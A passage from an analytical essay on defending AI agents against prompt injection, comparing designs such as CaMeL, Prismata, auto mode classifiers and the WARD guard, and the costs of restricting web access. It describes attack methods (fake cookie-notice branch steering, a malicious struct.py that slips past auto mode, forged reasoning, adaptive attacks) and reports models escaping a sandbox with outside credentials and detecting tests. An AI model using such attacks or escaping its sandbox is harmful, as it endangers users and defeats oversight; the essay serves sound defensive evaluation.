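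CaMeL is also slow. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that it averages 165 seconds per task on one model and 105 on another, roughly 10 to 100 times as long as the undefended agent takes. The analyst could easily wait three minutes for a valuation update, but someone asking an assistant to move a meeting probably would not wait that long.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual comparison is unfair to designs like CaMeL because it requires the defended agent to work without human help while letting the undefended agent take any action. Products such as OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot ask for the user's approval before consequential actions. If the undefended agent has to stop whenever it needs approval, it finishes far fewer tasks. The argument is strong for a bank, which would never let an unprotected agent change a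 valuation unsupervised. It is less relevant to low-risk work that would go ahead without approvals.

### Versions for web agents

CaMeL works best when each tool, such as *send_email*, has a clear meaning. An agent that operates a browser mostly clicks and types, and a click could open a menu or delete an account. The agent also has to look at the page to know what it can click, and the page mixes the site's own buttons with text from strangers. Several groups tried to solve these problems in 2026.

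Foerster and colleagues kept the fixed plan and made it much longer. Their planner never sees the screen, so it has to anticipate cookie notices, login pages and failed clicks, and write a branch for each. The average plan had 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, this design kept up to 57% of the performance of the strongest models. An attacker can still exploit the branches, which they call branch steering. They built an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice, and the agent followed its plan for closing cookie notices, clicked on the advertisement and was taken to the attacker's site.

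*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to hide the parts of a web page that the site's owner can't vouch for while letting the agent see the rest. The owner labels those parts, such as reviews and comments, and software replaces each one with a numbered placeholder. To get information about the hidden text, the agent queries a quarantined model and specifies the type of answer: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or a choice from a list. The agent is limited to five queries per placeholder and ten choices per list, which makes it harder to rebuild the hidden text letter by letter.

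They tested this with WASP, a benchmark that plants injections on copies of Reddit and of GitLab, a site for software projects. The original attacks no longer worked on recent models, so the researchers strengthened the GitLab ones by disguising the injections better and giving the agent a task that forced it to read the infected text. These attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an undefended Claude Sonnet 4, 8% with a protective prompt, and never with masking. When the researchers wrongly labelled the infected text as trusted, 6% succeeded. The agent completed all its tasks with masking on, and in separate tests without attacks, the typical cost per task rose by 5% to 84%.

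Prismata (Villa, Tan and two colleagues at UC Berkeley, 2026) doesn't need labels from the site's owner. A web page is a tree of nested elements. For each button or link, Prismata gives a labelling model only the user's task and the chain of elements from the top of the page down to that button or link. If the task doesn't require it, the software disables it. An injection elsewhere on the page can't influence this decision because it isn't in the labelling model's input. Prismata also reads each chain from the top down, and when it reaches a heading such as "Reviews", it marks everything below as untrusted before reading any of it.

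This relies on how websites are usually built, so the researchers checked 90,408 pieces of untrusted content from popular sites. Only 1.2% were part of a chain leading to something the agent could click or fill in, and about 0.1% had no heading or other sign to warn the labelling model first.

Prudentia, built by Kolluri and colleagues at Microsoft, tracks labels on data much as CaMeL does, but lets the agent choose when to read untrusted text. Once the agent reads such text, the software marks everything the agent does afterwards as untrusted, and the agent needs approval for consequential actions. The agent can also ask the user to endorse a text before reading it, so an email with ten tasks needs one approval instead of ten.

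| Design | Test | Successful attacks, without and with the defence | Tasks completed, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted Content Masking | Strengthened WASP attacks on GitLab | 17% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| Prismata | Pop-up attacks on copies of several sites | 85.5% → 0.7% | 29.9% → 26.6% |
| Prudentia | WASP on GitLab and Reddit, four models | 15–61% → 0% | 25–73% → 50–85%, under attack |

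On WASP, Prudentia's tasks were to post a comment or vote for a post, and the agent could do either without reading anything a stranger had written. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge this, and it explains why Prudentia needed no approvals. Their AgentDojo results are more informative. With the o3-mini model, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for Fides, the Microsoft design it builds on, and 24.3% for an agent that had to ask before every consequential action.

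The agent tested with Prismata completed less than a third of its tasks even without the defence, so the small drop in completed tasks may not predict how many a more capable agent would lose. The pop-ups used as attacks were also fairly crude, although Prismata blocked every attack in a smaller test where the attacks adapted to it.

None of these designs would let the bank's system read the open web safely while the valuation is open. Untrusted Content Masking and Prismata assume that the site's owner is honest and that the attacker can only post or buy an advertisement there, but someone who wanted Harrow's valuation could set up their own website. Both designs suit an agent that works on a few established sites, and Nikolić and colleagues suggest using theirs with a list of trusted domains. Prudentia doesn't assume that the owner is honest, but its policy can permit outbound requests that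 the agent makes before it reads any untrusted text. Under such a policy, a search for Harrow would go through because no attacker prompted it.

### Tasks that depend on what a page contains

A more basic objection is that research often depends on surprises. A good analyst reading Harrow's accounts might notice in a footnote that its largest customer is about to leave, and spend the rest of the day investigating that. A plan written in advance would not include a step for this. Villa and Tan consider this a reason why CaMeL's planning can't simply be applied to the web, where the next step nearly always depends on what is on the page.

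The objection is weaker when separate agents handle research and valuation. The research agent can browse freely, so it can follow up the footnote, but the form that passes its findings to the valuation agent has no field for a departing customer. One solution is for the research agent to write the analyst a note, which the software displays as plain text without links or images. The analyst checks the source and enters a lower revenue forecast. A prompt injection in the note can then reach the analyst but not the valuation agent.

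This brings a person back into the work, and people make mistakes. Nikolić and colleagues use a similar fallback. In their GitLab tests, four of the 41 kinds of task needed free text, such as a contributor's email address, which typed answers couldn't provide. The agent could get that text only if the user approved it, and with this option it completed as many tasks as an undefended agent. But Nikolić and colleagues assume that the user will never approve malicious text. Prudentia's endorsements carry a greater risk of this kind, because one careless approval lets in a whole document. If the document contains white text on a white background, the user may endorse that text without seeing it. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the approval screen to future work.

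How much this matters depends on the job. A quarterly valuation update uses the same few figures each time, so the form rarely needs to change. Deciding whether to bid for Harrow is mostly judgement about things nobody thought to put on a form, so an AI system limited to four fields would contribute very little.

### Building these systems

The engineering work is considerable. A CaMeL policy has to cover every tool, and Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies himself. Untrusted Content Masking needed 15 to 30 labelling rules per website. A language model can write these rules from the page's structure, but in tests it missed 5.8% of the groups of untrusted elements on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab. Foerster and colleagues report that making their restrictive design useful took as much work as building a normal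 agent.

Having the agent's own model write the security rules saves labour but weakens the protection. When Xu and colleagues tested Progent, a defence that works this way, attacks succeeded on 14 of the 15 models. Their own system, CapLite, derives its rules from the tools' descriptions. It lets an agent send or change something only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or destination, and otherwise asks the user. No attack succeeded in 13,935 attempts, and CapLite used fewer tokens than an undefended agent, but it completed only 28.1% of tasks. In the Harrow task, the analyst would have to confirm the revenue figure because it comes from a web page, not the request. This would be a nuisance in most work but is probably right for a takeover valuation.

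Mainstream products have adopted parts of these ideas. Chrome uses an isolated checking model, and Codex cloud has a separate online setup phase. Archestra, a small company, promotes the dual-model approach to businesses. But for sensitive work, the main protections that the large AI companies describe are still settings that turn features off, domain lists and approval requests. CaMeL and its 2026 successors have been tested mostly on benchmarks, and there is little public evidence of how they perform in daily use.

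A bank's engineers can build the two-agent version now, without waiting for a finished product. They already know how to set up what it needs: two accounts with different permissions, a form, and a short program that checks the form. Keeping the accounts separate is harder. If somebody later gives the research agent access to a shared folder for convenience, the bank again has a single agent that can both read the web and open the valuation.

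## The case for keeping the web and relying on resistant models

Some developers would leave live browsing on and rely on the model to ignore instructions planted in what it reads, and on a second model to check its actions. They point out that today's models follow injected instructions far less often than the models that first worried security engineers. A closed network also makes the system less useful to every user every day, to prevent an attack that most of them will never encounter.

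Most of the published evidence for this view comes from Anthropic, whose staff are confident in it. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, told Willison that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Her colleague Thariq Shihipar wrote that the company should have called its August 2026 results "defeating the lethal trifecta", a reference to Willison's three conditions for data theft.

### Injection rates in the system cards

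The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the report its developer published with the model, includes a test by the security firm Gray Swan that measured how often attackers hijacked each model within 15 attempts. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes most of the results, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the figure for Opus 4.8.

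| Model | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. Schneier, a security technologist, still considers prompt injection impossible to prevent in general, but he thinks developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

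Browser agents have improved too. Attackers hijacked the agent built on Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts without Anthropic's safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 browser scenarios.

Opus 5.5, released in September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). However, it is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. It also refused fewer malicious requests than any other model in Anthropic's agent tests, which left out the company's production safeguards. A low refusal rate matters when a user unknowingly pastes in an attacker's prompt, as Anthropic's employee did in the exercise with cloud credentials.

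OpenAI has published less. For the GPT-5.5 card, it tested only known attacks on connectors, which link ChatGPT to other services. In December 2025 it acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The GPT-5.6 figures above come from a comparison in a competitor's card, which does not include OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra.

Models have also become less likely to cross boundaries when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic put several in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could complete only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, which took most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's exercise, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of tasks. Mythos 5.1 did so in 21% of tasks, and Mythos 5.2, which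 Anthropic released in November, did so in 3.1%.

But Mythos 5.2 also wrote more often than any other recent Claude model that it might be in a test, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Injection benchmarks may have the same problem, because a web page with instructions to send a file of passwords looks very much like a test.

### How auto mode checks an agent

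Anthropic doesn't rely on the model alone. In Claude Code, a setting called auto mode replaces most approval requests with automated checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the process:

1. Claude fetches a web page, opens a file or runs a command. A detector scans the result before it enters the context and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent.
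2. Claude proposes its next action. Software allows low-risk actions, such as reading a file or editing code in the project folder, without any further check.
3. Other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a second model that decides whether the action is safe and matches what the user asked for. A fast first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged.
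4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to take over.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the web pages and Claude's explanations, so text on a hostile page can't reach the classifier directly, and a hijacked Claude can't give it reasons to approve an action. If a page contains instructions to upload a file of passwords for "validation", the classifier can block the upload because the user never asked for one.

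In Anthropic's early tests of auto mode, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to send data out. It also missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for that last rate is roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was arguably worse for anyone who already reviewed every action carefully.

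### Auto mode compared with human reviewers

Few people review every action carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with them switched off. When Claude presents whole plans for approval, users reject 39% of them, so the problem seems to be the constant small requests rather than indifference.

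The same post describes the study of 1,053 paid testers, 13.6% of whom refused a dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic gives the totals and the disagreements, and the other two cells can be calculated from these.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

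The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a careless approval could not damage anything of their own. A lawyer handling a client's files might pay more attention. The study also measured how well people recognise a dangerous command, which is different from spotting a web page that has misled their agent. Even so, a security plan is probably a bad one if it depends on someone reading the fiftieth request as carefully as the first.

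Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Separately, the safety company Apollo Research wrote attacks on the classifier, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across a set that included attacks Anthropic had never seen.

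Supporters of auto mode object to sandboxes mainly because they take work to maintain. Someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, but this may be because the most productive teams adopted it first. In August it made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

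### Trajectory Labs' test

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to measure prompt injection. Trajectory Labs kept its 72 scenarios secret from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as leaked data or financial fraud.

| Model | Without automated review | With automated review |
|---|---|---|
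| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but almost none succeeded without it either. If the 0.09% average success rate without auto mode covers the same three models at 720 attempts each, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts. A fall from two to zero could easily be luck, so the test is good evidence that the models resist these attacks but very weak evidence that auto mode adds protection.

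Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which excluded any protections in the two companies' browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of its automated review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

A result of zero doesn't mean a rate of zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in 720 attempts is (1 − p)⁷²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

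p = 1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.0042, or about 0.4%.

But the ten runs of each scenario are close to repetitions of one attack. If only the 72 scenarios are independent, the bound is ten times higher:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/72) ≈ 0.041, or about 4%.

Testing three Claude models doesn't improve the bound much, because they all faced the same attacks. Both calculations hold only if future attacks resemble these 72, so they put no limit on the success rate of a new kind of attack.

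### Small rates and many exposures

If a user faces n independent attacks that each succeed with probability p, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attack | After 3 attacks | After 100 attacks | After 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.4% | 1.2% | 33% | 98% |
| 4% | 11.5% | 98% | Nearly 100% |

An assistant that reads a thousand random web pages a day would encounter about three attacks a year. This low rate is the best argument for leaving the web open to ordinary users. A firm facing a determined attacker is in a different position, because the attacker decides how many attempts to make.

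The formula overstates the risk when an attacker keeps trying the same target. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an earlier Gray Swan benchmark in which a single attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts a 38% chance of success after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, 5% of scenarios might be vulnerable to every attack and the rest to none. The success rate would then be 5% after one attempt and still 5% after a thousand. A company could not tell from this average whether its own scenario was safe or had no protection.

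### Six thousand emails

The most public test of a resistant model was a challenge by Fernando Irarrázaval, who invited people to extract secrets from his AI assistant by emailing it. The assistant was a test copy of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6. According to Willison, about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and nobody obtained the secret. The challenge cost $500 in model use, and Google suspended the assistant's account because it received so many emails.

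If all 6,000 attempts were independent, this result would put an upper bound of about 0.05% on the success rate. Counting each person's attempts as one raises the bound to 0.15%, which is still impressive. But Irarrázaval's prompt told the assistant never to reveal credentials, run code or change its own files because of an email. An assistant that can treat every such request as hostile has an easier task than one that must act on a colleague's email and ignore an attacker's.

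The email challenge was a poor guide to how the same model behaved when it operated a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports from Anthropic's system card that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment, but in a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

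Willison took the challenge as a sign that the labs' training has made injection attacks much harder. He still wouldn't recommend a production system in which such an attack could cause irreversible damage.

### Rehberger's attack on auto mode

Less than two weeks after Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Johann Rehberger showed how to get past it. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, summarises the attack, which begins with an ordinary request to summarise something on the web:

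1. Claude Code downloads a ZIP archive and unpacks it.
2. It runs some code that loads base64, a standard Python module for encoding data.
3. That module needs another standard module called struct. Python finds a file named struct.py among the unpacked files and loads that instead.
4. The file contains the attacker's code, which now runs on the user's machine.

Rehberger claims this works 80% of the time against Opus 5. In a few runs Claude noticed the malware and tried to shut it down, but auto mode blocked the command.

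According to Collab365's *A Claude Code test exposes Auto Mode limits*, the rate comes from a small sample and has not been independently confirmed. If Rehberger had succeeded in eight of ten runs, for example, the 95% interval would be 44% to 97%. Even 44% is far above both bounds from Trajectory Labs' test, because those bounds are for different kinds of attacks.

A commenter on the forum Lobste.rs objected that this isn't a true prompt injection, since Claude never follows a malicious instruction from the website, and Willison agreed. The distinction matters little to the user, but it explains why training a model to ignore injected instructions may not help. The commands looked ordinary, and the classifier receives none of the output from Claude's tools, so the design that shields it from hostile text may also have hidden the suspicious file name.

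Willison had worried about something similar when Anthropic published its results. A software package might tell developers to run a second package before testing, supposedly to download model files, and the second package could steal their data. Developers routinely follow such instructions, and he could not see how any version of auto mode would catch a malicious one.

Rehberger advises running unattended coding agents in a sandbox, restricting their outbound network access, and keeping credentials out of their reach. An attacker's code could still run in the sandbox, but there would be little for it to steal and, with a careful domain allowlist, few places to send stolen data.

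### Attacks revised to beat a defence

Trajectory Labs' attacks were optimised against Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results, so the newer models faced attacks designed for a different model. A real attacker can buy the product, test attacks on it, and revise them until one works, which researchers call an adaptive attack.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their automated attacks repeatedly generated several pieces of text, scored how well each one worked, and rewrote the best. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers.

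One defence, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Separate detectors did no better on the whole. Adaptive attacks got past three of the four more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time.

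Many successful prompt injections do not look hostile. In one, the attacker tells a calendar assistant that a new company policy requires it to log each rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain file. A detector strict enough to block that sentence would also block a lot of ordinary office email.

People were better attackers than the automated search. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which more than 500 participants collectively beat every defence they faced. On a selected subset of the tests, the participants succeeded in 100% of cases and the automated search in 69%.

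The automated attackers had generous conditions, including plenty of computing power and, when attacking detectors, the confidence score for each attempt. Someone who plants text on a web page doesn't see those scores, though they can practise on their own copy of the product. The study also tested defences from 2025 or earlier, so it didn't measure a success rate against Opus 5. However, several of the defences that were broken had previously shown near-zero attack success rates against fixed attacks, which makes such a result much less reassuring.

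### Recognising an attack or recognising its source

A model could resist an injection by recognising that a command came from a web page and treating it as data, however the command is worded. It could also resist by recognising a familiar attack, such as a request to upload a file of passwords, but only the first method would protect it against a new kind of attack.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) concludes that models mostly do the second. This is the study in which forged reasoning mostly stopped working once the researchers changed its style. To find out why, they built probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whose text it is processing.

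The researchers trained the probes on ordinary web text. Each passage appeared several times under different labels, such as user text or tool output, so a probe could learn only the effect of the label. They then labelled real user messages as tool output. In four models, the probes still gave a 76% to 88% probability that the text came from the user, because its style outweighed the label.

This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. The researchers made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a secret file, using the same command each time but varying the text around it. In some versions, the surrounding text was just a claim that the command came from the user. The attack succeeded in 2% of the attempts where the probes rated the command least like a user's and 70% of those where they rated it most like a user's.

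In another test, the agent summarised a web page containing a hidden command to upload the file. The plain command worked at most 2% of the time on every model but one. With forged reasoning added, it worked 56% to 70% of the time on all the models. A company that had tested only the plain command would have thought most of them were nearly immune.

The attacks targeted OpenAI models up to GPT-5, and the probes examined only mid-sized open models, so neither is direct evidence about Opus 5 or GPT-5.6, which may recognise sources better. Still, a separate paper that Willison described in August 2026 found that models are much more likely to follow instructions planted in their own stored reasoning, which fits the same explanation.

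Ye and colleagues also argue that relying on familiar patterns makes a model less useful. A model that learns to distrust requests to upload files must also distrust such requests from the user. It could then refuse unnecessarily and lose some of the usefulness that supporters of resistant models hope to preserve.

### WARD, a guard trained against a changing attacker

One response to Nasr and colleagues is to use adaptive attacks in training. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that runs alongside a web agent. The guard uses the user's request, the page's HTML and a screenshot to classify the page as malicious or harmless. Its two versions, with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters, are small enough to finish before the agent does, so the guard adds no delay.

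The researchers trained it in three stages:

1. The guard learned from about 177,000 examples, roughly half of them malicious, based on real websites and on imitations of services such as email and social media.
2. It then learned from pages with text aimed at the guard itself, such as a fake verdict that the page is harmless. Without this stage, the larger version's detection rate fell as low as 17% on one benchmark when the researchers added such text.
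3. Finally, an attacking model wrote injections, remembered which had failed, and tried again. The researchers trained the guard on the ones that got through, then set the attacker to work on the improved guard.

The finished guard caught every attack in four outside benchmarks and more than 99% in the researchers' own. It wrongly flagged about 0.25% of the steps in ordinary browsing tasks, while an earlier guard flagged 7% to 13%, depending on its size. At the 0.25% rate, a 100-step task has about a 22% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent.

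WARD also held up fairly well against attackers who adapted. When the attacking model had five tries at each page, almost no attacks succeeded. With ten tries, it beat one version of the guard on 3.1% of pages and the other on 5.6%. In an outside test on different kinds of work, such as answering questions from documents, adaptive attacks succeeded about 3% of the time, compared with 46% to 92% for three older defences.

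These results are much better than those for Nasr and colleagues' targets, but attackers succeeded more often with ten tries than with five, and a patient attacker would make more than ten. These tests also used only software attackers, whereas people in Nasr and colleagues' competition found successful attacks that the automated search had missed.

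## What is lost when web access is restricted

When a company restricts an AI system's web access, more tasks fail, computing bills rise and more answers are wrong. The mix of these problems depends on the work. A coding agent mostly needs the web to download software, and a good domain allowlist covers most of that. An assistant that has to say who currently runs a supplier may need a page written last week, which is too recent to be in its training data.

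### Coding agents under company security rules

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured what coding agents lose when a company applies its usual security rules to them. Their test, Boundary-Bench, pairs each of 12 models with a harness, the software through which a model runs commands, such as Claude Code or Codex. Each pair attempted the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which are command-line jobs such as compiling a program or repairing a code repository. Each pair did every task three times at each of three policy levels, for 9,612 runs in all.

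| Policy level | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| Control | It has administrator rights, can write to any folder and can contact any site. |
| Non-root | It works as an ordinary user. The network stays open. |
| Strict | It works as an ordinary user with no way to regain privileges, writes only to its workspace and a few other folders, and contacts only 205 listed domains. |

At the strict level, all 12 pairs completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Success fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and cost rose by between 16.0% and 167.3%. Five of the pairs give an idea of the spread:

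| Model | Success, control → strict | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% → 74.9% | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% → 74.2% | +29.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% → 65.2% | +34.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% → 53.9% | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% → 55.1% | +21.4% |

Three attempts per task are too few to rank the models, and the researchers don't try to. They work for Accomplish AI, which paid for the tests, but they have released the code, so others can check the results.

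To see where the extra money went, researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna attempt two of the tasks 100 times each at the control and strict levels. It succeeded at building a C compiler about 84% of the time at both levels, but its success rate at training an image classifier fell from 90% at the control level to 29% at the strict level. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks. The increase nearly always came from the agent working around a blocked route by rebuilding its tools from source code or looking for substitute data.

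### How much of the loss came from the network

The strict policy restricted files and privileges as well as the network, so the figures above overstate the usefulness lost to a domain allowlist alone. Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible. Six of those required the agent to write to a protected folder. Only one became impossible because of the network restriction alone. It required a file from Hugging Face, which was not on the allowlist.

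The other 82 tasks remained solvable, and Davidovich and colleagues sorted every run on them by how it ended.

| Outcome | Control | Non-root | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Success fell by 5.6 points when the agents lost their administrator rights but kept open network access. It fell by only another 1.8 points when the researchers added the domain list, the protected folders and the tighter privilege limits together. Four of the 12 pairs did slightly better at this strict level than at the non-root level, probably by chance.

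The allowlist may have lowered performance by more than 1.8 points, because the order of the steps matters. An agent that has already failed a task for lack of administrator rights can't fail it again when its download site is blocked. If the researchers had closed the network first, some of the 5.6-point loss might have been attributed to the network restriction. A fourth policy level with only the allowlist would show its separate effect, but Boundary-Bench doesn't include one.

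Almost all the losses were on tasks where the policy broke the benchmark's own solution. At the strict level, this happened on 32 of the 82 tasks. The researchers wrote another solution for each, but the agents often failed to find one. Their success rate on these tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the average cost was 2.59 times as high. On the 50 tasks where the benchmark's solution still worked, success fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be noise. The network limit contributed to the break on 17 of the 32 tasks and was the only cause on six. Before deploying an agent, a company can run the same check by trying its existing build scripts under the new rules to see which ones break.

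The 205-domain list was generous. The researchers adapted it from Anthropic's default list for Claude Code on the web and added no domains for the tasks. An agent that found one site blocked could usually get the same file from another. In one statistics task, agents could not reach the main archive for the R programming language, so they tried several mirrors before finding the package on a listed Ubuntu server.

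Such a permissive list is less secure. It includes gist.github.com, where anyone can post text, and *.amazonaws.com, the wildcard that PromptArmor warns about. Two of the researchers' workarounds fetch files from storage under that wildcard, so a company that removed it would block one route for stolen data but break both workarounds. The losses were therefore measured with a list that a competent thief could probably get around, and a stricter list would presumably cause greater losses.

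Blocked requests also create work for whoever reads the logs. Of the 2,051 strict runs with complete records, 500 included at least one blocked network request. Those 500 runs averaged 10.5 blocked requests each, and one had 171. Some of these requests were probably automatic retries by package installers. A security team that investigated every blocked request as a possible attack would spend most of its time on agents trying to install software.

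The agents learned of each restriction only from an error message. An agent whose instructions named the permitted sites might waste less time, but this was not tested. Even without such help, the loss on the solvable tasks was much smaller than CaMeL's loss in the tests on mostly small models, though those tests used different models and different work.

### Factual questions with and without search

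For questions of fact, researchers can compare the same model's answers with search on and off. Kale (2025) did this with four models in *Look It Up*, a single-author preprint since updated with tests from August 2026. The first set has 783 questions about facts from before the models' training ended, such as who held an office in a given year. The second has 288 questions whose answers changed after training ended, such as who holds that office now. The models could search up to twice per question but did not have to.

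| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, with search | Changed facts, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% |

Search helped a great deal even with facts that had not changed. A model's memory of obscure people and organisations is patchy. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests, uses rare subjects and questions with several steps because they are hard for models without search. The size of the gain is less certain for the two larger models. Kale's question-by-question counts for them imply improvements more than twice as large as those in the table, and the paper does not explain the difference.

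The models answered between 6% and 12.5% of the questions about changed facts without searching, and they got all of those wrong. This follows from the design, because the set contains only questions whose old answer is no longer right. The result therefore doesn't measure how often a model's knowledge is out of date in ordinary use. But once a fact has changed, even a better model can't answer correctly without information newer than its training.

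A model can get current facts without browsing the web itself. In a second test, Kale had ordinary software run each search on Google, take the top two results, and give the model a summary of their titles and snippets. Accuracy on the changed facts rose to between 85% and 91%, well above what the models achieved with their own search tools. This also suits sensitive work better than live browsing, because the model never opens a web page. Google still receives the search query, so the company has to keep private details out of it.

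Kale found that search widened the average gap between models' stated confidence and their accuracy, from 8 to 14 percentage points without search to 17 to 27 with it. Users with search on get more correct answers, but the models' stated confidence gives them less warning about the wrong ones.

The smaller models gained most, and *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports the same pattern for five Qwen3 models that used web search to find and correct false claims. A company that has to work offline can therefore recover some of the lost accuracy by paying for a larger model, if the facts are old enough for that model to have learned them.

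### Legal, medical and regulatory questions

Professional work needs sources as well as answers. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 950 conversations about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, with instructions to cite a source for each factual claim. For everything except programming, a judging system then looked for the source, read its full text and checked whether it supported the claim. A claim counted as a hallucination if its source did not exist or did not support it.

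Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of about 60% without web search and about 30% with it. Even 30% is far too high for a lawyer or doctor to use the answers unchecked. A typical error with search is citing a real paper for a detail that isn't in it, which a reader will catch only by opening the paper. The system that judged the answers also makes mistakes. It agreed with human reviewers on 87.9% of its decisions about content.

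Much of this material was old, with research papers from 2023 or earlier and medical guidelines that were public before 2023. So search helped mostly by letting the model read the text, which does not have to be on the live web. A hospital could store its guidelines on its own servers and give the model a tool to search them. Fan and colleagues did not test an internal collection, but I expect one would recover much of the gain when it contains the right document.

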